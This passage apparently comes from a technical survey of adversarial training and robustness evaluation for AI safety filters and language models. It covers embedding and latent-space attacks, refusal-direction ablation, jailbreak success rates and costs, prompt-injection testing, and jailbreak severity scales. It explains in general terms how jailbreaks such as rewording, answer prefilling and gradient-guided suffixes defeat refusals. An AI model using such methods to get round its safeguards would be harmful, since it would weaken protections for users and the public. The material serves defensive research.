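Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoid the search by altering the numbers in each word's embedding instead. Given a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful reply $\hat{y}$, their attack adds a small vector to the embedding of each token. It takes ten gradient steps towards making $\hat{y}$ more likely, and never moves an embedding by more than $\varepsilon$. Training then reduces

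$$-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to a reply. The first term rewards the refusal and the second penalises the harmful reply. In CAT, the main version of the method, a third term trains the model on ordinary conversations so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

The method also avoids the labelling problem. The researchers assume that a harmful request is still harmful after a small shift in its embeddings, so nobody has to read the altered version to label it. Most altered versions couldn't be read anyway, because they don't correspond to any sequence of words.

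Each CAT attack takes 20 passes, and one training step took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2. CAT also protected against attacks in real text. An automated attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request succeeded on 16 of 40 requests (40%) against a model trained with R2D2, and on 4 of 40 (10%) against the same kind of model trained with CAT. The same fine-tuning without the perturbations did not improve robustness. The rewording attack still often succeeded against two of the other models after CAT.

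Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood had used a related technique, training all four classifiers, including the baseline, with small perturbations of the inputs. Contractors with the rewriting tool still beat the baseline in 13 minutes on average, so these perturbations were not enough to stop a person who chose the words.

### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the model. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into early layers $f$, which turn the input into internal activations, and later layers $g$, which turn those into an output. The attacker adds $\delta$ between the two:

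$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(f(u_i)+\delta_i),\,z_i\big).$$

The training can be useful even if no real attacker has access to these activations. The later layers represent concepts more abstractly than the input does, so a small change there might trigger a failure that would take a long search to trigger with words. The attack can also produce activations that no real input would. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage because the training may then cover failures that nobody has found an input for. But some of the training may also go toward resisting activations that will never occur. To limit this, they keep each altered activation within the range observed in the current batch.

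The researchers tested the method on Redwood's data, using the same type of classifier but training it only on ordinary snippets. Perturbing the third of 24 layers improved the trade-off between ordinary performance and performance on Redwood's human-written attacks by only 1.1% more than perturbing the embeddings did. On images, the advantage over perturbing pixels was 68% across 18 kinds of attack not used in training. They chose which layer to perturb partly by how robust the results were, which somewhat favours the latent method.

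Casper and colleagues' attacker just tries to increase the loss. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give their attacker a specific harmful reply to aim for, as Xhonneux and colleagues do. It perturbs the activations at four layers at once, as well as the embeddings. Their training took nine times as many passes as ordinary refusal training, whereas R2D2 took 6,558 times as many.

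| What the attack alters | Cost | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | About 10 extra passes per image | Every altered image is a possible input |
| Words | About 2,570 passes per full search | Real text, though often gibberish |
| Word embeddings | 20 passes per example | Most results match no text |
| Activations and embeddings together | 9 times ordinary refusal training | Some states can't arise from any input |

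### Learning the style instead of the harm

A filter can often reduce its training loss by detecting how attacks are written. In Redwood's ordinary training data, the odds of an injury were 10 to 90. In the tool-assisted rewrites they were 62 to 38, about 15 times as high. A classifier that detected only the odd wording of a rewrite could therefore have reduced its loss by raising its score for that example.

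Harmless examples in the same style remove this shortcut. Redwood would have needed nine harmless rewrites for every injurious one, or about 27,000 in total, to make the wording of the rewrites completely uninformative, but it had about 1,900. The GPT-3 paraphrases were better balanced, and their style raised the odds that an example was injurious by a factor of only 2.4.

Fewer examples could be enough if they came in pairs. After writing a snippet that disguises a stabbing, a contractor could write a near-copy in which the knife misses. The two snippets share a style but have opposite labels, so the filter has to use what happens in them to label both correctly.

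Redwood's classifier seems to have learned the shortcut only weakly. If it had relied fully on style, it would have scored most rewrites above 50%, but dmz found almost none that high. With such a strict threshold, though, even a slightly higher score for odd wording could have blocked many attacks.

Xhonneux and colleagues found a clearer case in a model trained with R2D2. Collections of harmful requests tend to use blunt commands, and the model had learned to refuse requests because they were phrased that way. It refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when the request began "Could you please". The same polite opening got it to answer a dangerous request that it had refused as a command. R2D2's training had included ordinary conversations, but these were written in a different style from the harmful requests and did not prevent the problem. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed the same tendency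 in their own models, though those refused far fewer harmless commands.

Later work deliberately adds harmless requests that sound harmful. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, train on 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless ones, including 200 of this kind. They call these 200 critical for stopping the model from refusing every request that contains certain words.

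### Attacks left out of training

Developers can detect style learning by testing the retrained filter on a held-out attack. The warning sign is a large gain against the attack used in training and little or none against the held-out one. Harmless text in the attack's style helps to explain the result:

| Attack used in training | Held-out attack | Harmless text in the attack's style | Likely explanation |
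|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Blocked | Released | The filter recognises the harm better |
| Blocked | Released | Blocked | It has learned the style |
| Blocked | Released | Released | It has learned a narrow kind of harm, or memorised examples |
| Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | It may just be stricter overall |

The last pattern is the reason to compare filters at the same false positive rate on ordinary text.

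Training can even make a model worse against held-out attacks. In Casper and colleagues' image experiment, most versions trained on small pixel changes became less robust to the other 18 kinds of attack. A few improved, and the researchers who designed those attacks had found that such training could help. Coalson and Hong also got mixed results when they applied CAT to Llama 2. A gradient-guided search for a text suffix succeeded 58% of the time before training and 19.5% after, but the rewording attack's success rate rose from 11% to about 31%. The suffix search follows the model's gradients, as CAT's own attack does, whereas the rewording attack changes how the whole request reads.

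Sheshadri and colleagues had more even results with Llama 3. They trained one version to refuse plain harmful requests and another with embedding and latent perturbations as well. Neither trained on any of the attacks in the test:

| Attack success rate | Original | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewording by a second model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
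| Supplying the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Gradient-guided search (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Gradient-guided search (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Refusal training alone made the rewording attack more successful, while the perturbations made every kind of attack less successful. The true success rates may be lower, because the researchers estimate that in some cases most of the successes their automatic grader counted were mistakes. But they also broke the model with prompts they wrote by hand.

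The gap between training attacks and real ones might narrow if the perturbations imitated what real attacks do inside the model. Coalson and Hong looked at the difference between a model's average activations on harmful requests that it refuses and on harmless requests. Removing the direction of this difference from the model's activations is enough to stop most refusals. All six jailbreak methods they examined weakened the model's activation along this direction, by up to 83%.

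Their training therefore removes the direction and teaches the model to refuse without it. The model then develops a new direction for refusal. The researchers find it and remove it along with the old one, and the process repeats. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning all the directions found so far, each activation $h$ becomes $h-QQ^{\top}h$ whenever the model trains on a harmful request. The model must then learn several separate ways to refuse, so an attack that disables one should leave the others working.

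This reduced the success rates of the six attacks by 90% to 97% across five models, to an average of 1.6%, although training used no jailbreak prompts. But Coalson and Hong had already found that all six attacks weaken the refusal direction, so the test favoured their defence. A jailbreak that did not weaken it would be a harder test.

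## Measuring whether the system became more robust

After retraining a filter, developers need to know whether it has become harder to beat in general or only against the attacks in its training data. They can measure this in several ways, and a filter can improve on one measure without improving on the others.

| Measure | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker time per failure | How much work one kind of attacker needs | How other attackers would do |
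| Failures per thousand attempts | How systems compare on the same attacks | Whether better attacks exist |
| False negative rate on held-out attacks | Whether the gain carries over to attacks left out of training | How often such attacks occur in use |
| Every filter against every attack set | Whether training removed weaknesses or replaced them with new ones | Weaknesses that no attacker found |
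| Severity | Whether the remaining failures do less harm | How many failures remain |

### Attackers' time and money

Redwood's measure, the attackers' time per confirmed success, gives a fair comparison only if equally skilled people attack each classifier. Ziegler and colleagues therefore had every contractor spend at least three days on each one. They equalized the time spent on each classifier rather than the number of snippets, because contractors who were unusually good against one classifier could skew the result. Their web page clocked out anyone inactive for five minutes and rescaled the scores so that every classifier's threshold appeared to be 5%.

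If successes come at random, the standard error of the average is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of its value after $k$ successes, or 20% after 25 and 10% after 100. An experiment of that size can detect a doubling like Redwood's but could easily miss a gain of 10%.

A system can still be easy for a determined attacker to break after a large increase in attacker time. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the time needed to find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safeguards forbid) rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models within six months. The UK AI Security Institute, where Davies works, still broke every system it tested. Seven hours is a day's work for one expert, and once that expert publishes the jailbreak, other people can copy it in seconds. Attacker time therefore measures only how long the first discovery takes.

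FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, measures the cost of finding an attack in dollars. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* (2026), describes a search for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cybersecurity. The researchers combined over 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. A universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

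The attacker's skill made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks (63) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones (385), though both used the same toolkit. An attacker with other tools might also succeed where this search failed. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. That jailbreak is compatible with FAR.AI's result, because FAR.AI tested simple, documented techniques and presents its standard as a minimum.

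### Failures per thousand attempts

A fixed list of attacks makes models easy to compare. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* ranked language models by how many harmful answers they gave to the same 1,000 prompts, until the company retired the ranking in January 2025. Such a list becomes less informative as it ages, since developers may train on similar prompts. It also doesn't include the changes a real attacker would make in response to a model's defences.

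A failure rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tests whether instructions hidden in a document or web page can take control of a model that reads it. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the best model in these tests gave way 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and the worst 94.3% of the time. If each attack has an independent chance $q$ of success, the chance that at least one of 15 works is

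$$1-(1-q)^{15}.$$

A result of 2.3% then implies that $q$ is about 0.16%. With 1,000 attacks instead of 15, at least one would succeed against the same model 79% of the time. The true figure could be much lower, because the attacks may not be independent. If, for example, a few situations are easy to exploit and the rest are nearly impossible, more attempts would add little. A test with 15 attacks can't distinguish these cases, so its result applies only to an attacker who stops at 15.

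Some benchmarks compare a model's performance under attack with its performance without one. MLCommons, an industry consortium, calls the drop in a model's safety score under attack the Resilience Gap, and found that none of 39 models kept its original score. The comparison separates weakness under attack from poor safety in general, but a small gap can be misleading. A model that falls from 60 to 55 has a smaller gap than one that falls from 95 to 85, although the second is still much safer under attack.

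A model can also lower its failure rate by refusing more requests. Scale AI's *Fortress* therefore pairs each of its 1,010 adversarial prompts with a similar harmless one and reports the rate of needless refusals alongside the risk score.

### Why an attack set is biased against its target

A filter misses every attack in a set built against it, because attackers submit only the attacks that succeed. This was true of each of Redwood's classifiers. No other filter can do worse on that set, so even a copy retrained on the same data with a different random seed would seem to be an improvement.

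To see how large the bias can be, suppose attackers write 1,000 texts that all contain injuries. The old filter misses 200, the new one misses 80, and 70 of these texts fool both. Retraining has therefore reduced the miss rate from 20% to 8%. If the developers keep only the successful attacks, they get this table instead:

| | The 200 texts that fooled the old filter | The 80 texts that fooled the new filter |
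|---|---|---|
| Old filter misses | 100% (by construction) | 87.5% |
| New filter misses | 35% | 100% (by construction) |

Misses fell from 100% to 35% on the first set, but the new filter did worse than the old one on the second, so testing on only one set would be misleading.

The two remaining cells can still show which filter is better. If $m_{\text{old}}$ and $m_{\text{new}}$ are the filters' miss rates on all the attempts and $m_{\text{both}}$ is the share that fools both, the cells equal $m_{\text{both}}/m_{\text{old}}$ and $m_{\text{both}}/m_{\text{new}}$. Dividing one by the other gives

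$$\frac{m_{\text{both}}/m_{\text{old}}}{m_{\text{both}}/m_{\text{new}}}=\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{m_{\text{old}}}=\frac{35\%}{87.5\%}=0.4,$$

which is the true ratio of 8% to 20%. Redwood's classifiers showed the same kind of asymmetry. The calculation is exact only if both sets come from the same pool of attempts, though. Redwood's contractors adjusted each snippet to suit the classifier they were attacking, so a ratio from Redwood's data would be a rough guide at best.

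Developers can reduce the bias by saving every attempt, including unsuccessful ones, or by collecting the test attacks against a third filter. The third filter should be roughly equally similar to the two being compared, since similar filters tend to share weaknesses.

### What random testing can establish

Random testing avoids this bias because nobody selects the texts for having fooled a particular filter. But it needs enormous samples when failures are rare. If a system fails at rate $r$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent outputs is $(1-r)^n$, which is close to $e^{-rn}$ for small $r$. Setting this to 5% gives

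$$e^{-rn}=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a test of $n$ outputs finds no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is at most about $3/n$, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After 50,000 clean outputs, for example, the rate could still be as high as one in 17,000.

To support a failure rate of one in 100 million, a team would have to check 300 million outputs and find no failures. At ten seconds per output, that would take about 830,000 hours, or more than 400 people working full time for a year. A single failure would raise the required number of outputs to about 474 million.

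Comparing two filters also takes a large sample. Suppose one filter misses an injury in two of every 100,000 random snippets and the other in one. Researchers testing the filters on separate samples would need about 2.3 million snippets for each to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The bound also applies only to the kind of output the team sampled. FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks found no universal jailbreaks on two of its models, so at most about 0.3% of the random combinations its toolkit can produce are likely to be universal jailbreaks on either model. Its 500 expert-guided attacks support no such bound, because experts chose them rather than sampling them at random.

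### Correcting for rejected completions

A random test of a filtered generator can also underestimate how often released sentences contain injuries. Ziegler and colleagues drew one raw completion for each test prompt, so a prompt on which the filter rejects most completions will rarely contribute an accepted one. In use, the generator redraws after a rejection, so such a prompt produces a released sentence about as often as any other. If the filter also makes more mistakes on these prompts, the simple share of injuries among accepted test completions will be lower than the share among released sentences.

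The appendix of their paper corrects for this with a weighted estimator. As before, $h(x,y)$ is the human label (here 1 for an injury and 0 for none) and $a(x)$ is the filter's acceptance rate on prompt $x$. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if the filter accepts the completion and 0 otherwise. The share of released completions with an injury on prompt $x$ is the share that are both accepted and injurious, divided by $a(x)$. Averaged over prompts, the failure rate is

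$$F=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim g}[A(x,y)\,h(x,y)]}{a(x)}\right]=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\frac{A(x,y)\,h(x,y)}{a(x)}\right].$$

Each accepted completion thus counts with weight $w(x)=1/a(x)$. The average of $A(x,y)/a(x)$ is 1, so dividing by the total weight of the accepted completions gives an estimate of $F$ from a test set:

$$\hat F=\frac{\sum_{\text{accepted}}w(x)\,h(x,y)}{\sum_{\text{accepted}}w(x)}.$$

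The paper's formula sums over the whole test set. Taken literally, it would count injuries the filter blocked and give a failure rate of at least 2%. The published estimates are around 3 in 100,000, so the researchers must have included only accepted completions.

Here is the calculation for three invented prompts that are equally common in use, with 10,000 raw completions of each:

| Prompt | Accepted | Injuries among accepted | Weight | Weighted accepted | Weighted injuries |
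|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picnic | 8,000 | 8 | 1.25 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Quarrel | 5,000 | 10 | 2 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Sword fight | 1,000 | 30 | 10 | 10,000 | 300 |
| **Total** | **14,000** | **48** | | **30,000** | **330** |

Without the weights, the failure rate would appear to be 48 in 14,000, or 0.34%. The weighted estimate is 330 in 30,000, or 1.1%, which is the average of the three prompts' rates (0.1%, 0.2% and 3%). The unweighted estimate is less than a third of the true rate because the sword fight prompt, which has the 3% rate, supplies only 7% of the accepted completions.

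Redwood's researchers estimated $a(x)$ by generating 100 more completions for each prompt, and got weights between 1 and 100. The weights in a test of about 100,000 prompts add up to roughly 100,000, so the baseline's estimate of 3.0 failures per 100,000 implies that its two misses had a combined weight of about 3. One more miss with a weight of 100, on a prompt where the filter accepts 1% of completions, would have raised the estimate to about 100 per 100,000. The researchers warn that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they calculated them by resampling the test data, which can't account for a heavily weighted miss that wasn't in it.

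### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Testers need fewer outputs if they concentrate on situations where failure is more likely and then correct for that choice. Suppose 1% of prompts are fight scenes, where one released sentence in 10,000 adds an injury, and the system never fails elsewhere. The overall failure rate is then one in a million. A random test would need a million released sentences on average to find one failure, while a test on fight scenes alone would need 10,000. Testers could then multiply the fight-scene rate by 1% to get the overall rate. Their estimate would be too low if the system also failed outside fight scenes. If those failures added one per million sentences overall, the true rate would be twice the estimate.

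In 2018, Jonathan Uesato and co-workers used a method of this kind to test programs that drove a simulated car or controlled a simulated human body. A good program fails too rarely to reveal its weaknesses, so the researchers trained a predictor on the failures of less robust versions. They then tested the good program mostly in situations the predictor picked out, and reweighted the results. The method works best if the good program's failures resemble those of the weaker versions. Redwood's classifiers fit this condition fairly well, since the attacks that fooled the final one also fooled most of the earlier ones.

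Ziegler and colleagues suggested trying techniques similar to adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. The tester needs a measure of danger that rises gradually towards failure. From 1,000 random texts, the tester keeps the most dangerous 100, makes small random changes to them to produce 1,000 new texts at least as dangerous, and repeats. If the texts reach failure after eight cuts, the estimated probability is $0.1^8$, or one in 100 million, and the tester needed thousands of texts instead of 300 million. The random changes must preserve how common each kind of text is in ordinary use, or the estimate will be wrong. For the injury filter, a suitable measure of danger is also hard to find. A low filter score isn't enough by itself, because most texts with low scores are harmless.

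The paper also mentions semidefinite relaxation, which calculates a guaranteed upper limit by replacing a hard maximisation with an easier one whose answer is never lower. This method requires an exact mathematical description of the inputs, which exists for small changes to an image but not for all realistic text.

In 2025, Erik Jones and co-workers forecast rare behaviour in language models by extrapolation. For each query, they estimated the probability that the model would respond in an unwanted way, even if that probability was far too small to show up in a few samples. When the unwanted response is a specific string of words, its probability is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each successive token. The researchers found that the largest of these response probabilities grows predictably as the number of queries increases, and they used this trend to forecast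 the risk for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad response, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a chance of one in 100,000. If the trend continues, the riskiest of a million queries will have a chance of one in 1,000. But the forecast assumes that later queries are of the same kind as the tested ones. An attacker looks for the riskiest queries and may find one much sooner than the trend predicts.

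### Fresh attackers, a stated budget and full knowledge

Developers have often reported high robustness for defences that attackers then broke by adapting to them. They should therefore test a retrained filter with new attackers who have full knowledge of the defence and a stated budget.

The attackers who test the filter should not be the people or programs that supplied its training data, because the filter may have learned their habits. The attackers should know which rules the filter enforces and how the developers trained it, and ideally have a copy to experiment on. Otherwise the filter may withstand the test only because they lack information that later attackers could obtain. Testing with fully informed attackers may make the filter look weaker than it is against ordinary users, so developers can also report a result for attackers without inside information.

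The budget should cover working hours, attempts, money and access. Anthropic invites outside researchers to submit cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The program brings in new attackers, but the number of reports is hard to interpret unless we know how many people tried and for how long.

A stated budget also makes a failed search easier to interpret. FAR.AI concludes from its unsuccessful searches that a universal jailbreak on either model costs more than $14,200 to find. If that was the cost of the whole search, the conclusion is slightly too strong, because a search can fail through bad luck. If every dollar has the same chance of success, the $3/n$ rule gives 95% confidence that the average cost is at least about $4,700. Even $4,700 is 17 times the cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

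### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

None of these counts distinguishes a trivial failure from a dangerous one. Redwood's severity ratings, which also reflected how likely the injury was to have happened, came from a single researcher. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, proposed a common scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* describes four scores from 0 to 3:

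| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing tools or models offer | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works unchanged on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
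| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two factors measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the result. For example, a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic adds little to an attacker's capability, since black-market services already sell such attacks. The Forum says a score of 0 doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and leaves such cases to ordinary security procedures.

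Anthropic had published a similar draft in July, with five levels from informational to critical. A jailbreak that gives an attacker no new capability gets the lowest rating, regardless of its other scores. Reviewers may raise the calculated rating but can't lower it. Anthropic illustrates the effect of timing with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

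The Forum's baseline moves in the same way, so a jailbreak's rating can fall while the filter stays as weak as before. A moving baseline is reasonable for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, but it makes the ratings unsuitable for tracking a filter's robustness over several years. To track that, developers would have to save old jailbreaks and rerun them on each new version of the filter. The Forum advises against relying on the framework yet, and Kumari, in *Explained*, gives 21 December 2026 as the deadline for comments on this first version.

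## Why robustness can cost accuracy: theory and image classifiers

Redwood's filter did no worse on ordinary text after adversarial training, but image classifiers usually lose some accuracy on ordinary photographs. (When language models get worse, they often over-refuse, which means they refuse harmless requests.) Researchers can measure the loss in images precisely as a drop in clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an adversary may alter each image within a stated limit. Researchers disagree about whether the loss in clean accuracy is unavoidable or comes from too little data or poor training methods.

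### A task in which robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d+1$ features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1).$$

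The feature $x_1$ matches the label $y$ with probability $p$, for example 0.95. Each of the other features is a random number with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta=0.03$. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its expected value is three standard deviations from zero. Its sign therefore matches the label 99.9% of the time, and training for clean accuracy alone will produce a classifier that relies on the weak features.

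Suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06. It can shift the average of the weak features from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side, and a classifier that uses this average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the adversary.

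Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most $\delta p/(1-p)$ against this adversary. (Here $\delta$ is an error rate, not an alteration to the input as in earlier formulas.) For $p=0.95$ and $\delta=0.01$, the cap is

$$\frac{0.01\times0.95}{0.05}=19\%.$$

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% accuracy on attacked examples. This cap rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy, which a classifier can reach by using only the strong feature.

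The proof works because attacked examples look exactly like clean examples of the opposite class. On clean data, the weak features together indicate the true label. Let $a$ be the classifier's error rate on clean examples where the strong feature agrees with the weak features, and $b$ its error rate on clean examples where they conflict. The clean error is $pa+(1-p)b$, which is at most $\delta$.

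The adversary makes the weak features indicate the wrong label. If the strong feature is right, the attacked example now looks like a clean conflict from the opposite class. The classifier would misclassify such a clean example with probability $b$, so it gets the attacked one right with probability $b$. If the strong feature is wrong, all the features indicate the wrong label, and the classifier is right with probability $a$. Since $p\ge\tfrac12$,

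$$\text{robust accuracy}\le pb+(1-p)a\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\big[pa+(1-p)b\big]\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

In the numerical example, conflicts make up 5% of the clean data. A classifier with a total error of 1% can get at most a fifth of them wrong, so its prediction must match the weak features on at least four fifths. The attack turns 95% of all examples into conflicts in which the weak features are wrong, and the classifier gets at most a fifth of those right.

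The conflict between robustness and accuracy depends on the assumption that only features the adversary can reverse could raise accuracy above 95%. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assume no classifier for the task is both robust and very accurate. With three independent strong features, each right 95% of the time, a majority vote would be right 99.3% of the time and the adversary could not affect it. The conflict also requires a strong enough adversary. If the adversary could change each feature by only 0.01, the average of the weak features would still be right 97.7% of the time. More training data would not remove the conflict, because it comes from the task itself.

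The theorem shows that a trade-off can exist, but only experiments can show whether real images resemble this task. Tsipras and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training ignored the weakest ones. When they used ordinary training and gradually added weaker pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell, as in the constructed task. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy from 92.2% to 89.6% when the adversary could change each pixel by 2 levels out of 255, to 86.5% with 4 levels and to 79.6% with 8.

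People seem to be a counterexample to this trade-off, since they recognise photographs accurately and tiny changes rarely fool them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than the best models on some benchmarks. They also argue that a model might rely on fragile features for its accuracy even if a robust alternative exists, so adversarial training would lower its accuracy by removing those features. That is plausible, but the loss would then come from how models learn, not from the task.

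### Natural error and boundary error

A model can fail on an attacked image for two reasons, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

Natural error is the share of images that the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to its decision boundary that an allowed alteration changes the answer. Their training method, TRADES, has a term in its loss for each:

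$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(u),z\big)+\beta\max_{\lVert u'-u\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(u),f_\theta(u')\big)\Big].$$

Here $u$ is the original image, $z$ its label, $u'$ the altered image and $f_\theta$ the model's output. The first term penalises wrong answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the outputs for the original and altered images, whether or not the original answer was right. Both this method and Mądry and colleagues' use projected gradient descent to search for the worst $u'$, but their objective compares the output for the altered image with the label.

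The weight $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, controls how much stability counts relative to clean accuracy. At $\beta=0$ the method is ordinary training. A very large $\beta$ favours a model that gives every image the same answer, which is perfectly stable and useless. The researchers trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with different weights:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
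|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As $\beta$ rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18.2 points and reduces clean accuracy by 4.3, while raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only 6.0 points and reduces clean accuracy by 5.3. The tradeoff also depends on the task. On handwritten digits, with a different network, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 4.6 points and reduced clean accuracy by 0.25.

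With a larger network and $\beta=1$, TRADES reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The model of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% and 47.0% under the same attack, so part of its loss in accuracy was avoidable. Better training can improve both accuracies at once, even though changing $\beta$ within one method trades one for the other.

### Too little data

A robust and accurate classifier may exist but take far more examples to learn than one that is only accurate. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a task with two classes whose averages are $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$. Each example is its class average plus random noise in each of $d$ features. A typical entry of $\theta^*$ has size 1, and the noise is much larger, with a standard deviation of around $d^{1/4}$.

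One labelled example is enough to build a classifier with a clean error of at most 1%. With any learning algorithm, a classifier needs about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples to be robust against changes of up to $\varepsilon$ per feature, where $d$ is the number of features, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. For the same $\varepsilon$, a classifier whose inputs have 100 times as many features therefore needs roughly ten times as many examples to be robust.

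The square root comes from noise in the learned weights. A simple classifier weights each feature by its average over $n$ training examples, after flipping the signs of examples from the second class. Each weight is the true value plus noise of about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$. On a new clean example, the errors in thousands of weights mostly cancel, but an adversary can make them add up by shifting every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction opposite to its weight's sign. This lowers the classifier's total by around $\varepsilon\,d\cdot d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$, while the true signal contributes about $d$. The signal is larger only if $n$ exceeds about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

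Schmidt and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Under attack, their network classified nearly all the training images correctly, but only 47% of the test images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of the test images correctly. On handwritten digits, robust accuracy was nearly as high on test images as on training images.

The shortage explains why robust accuracy is low, but not why clean accuracy falls. In 2020, Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues showed that correctly labelled extra examples can make a model worse on ordinary inputs when it has too little data. Suppose the right answer is ten times the first of two measurements and does not depend on the second. A learner that keeps its weights as small as the data allow starts with a weight of 0 on each. If it then receives an extra example in which both measurements are 1 and the correct answer is 10, the smallest weights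 that fit are 5 and 5. If the measurements are uncorrelated, with means of zero and variances of 1 and 10, the mean squared error rises from 100 to 275. Another example, in which the first measurement is 1 and the second is 0, would correct the weights to 10 and 0.

Some of the additional data can be unlabelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into an accuracy part, which needs labels, and a stability part, which does not. The second term of TRADES can use unlabelled images for the same reason. Training on unlabelled images improved robustness on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

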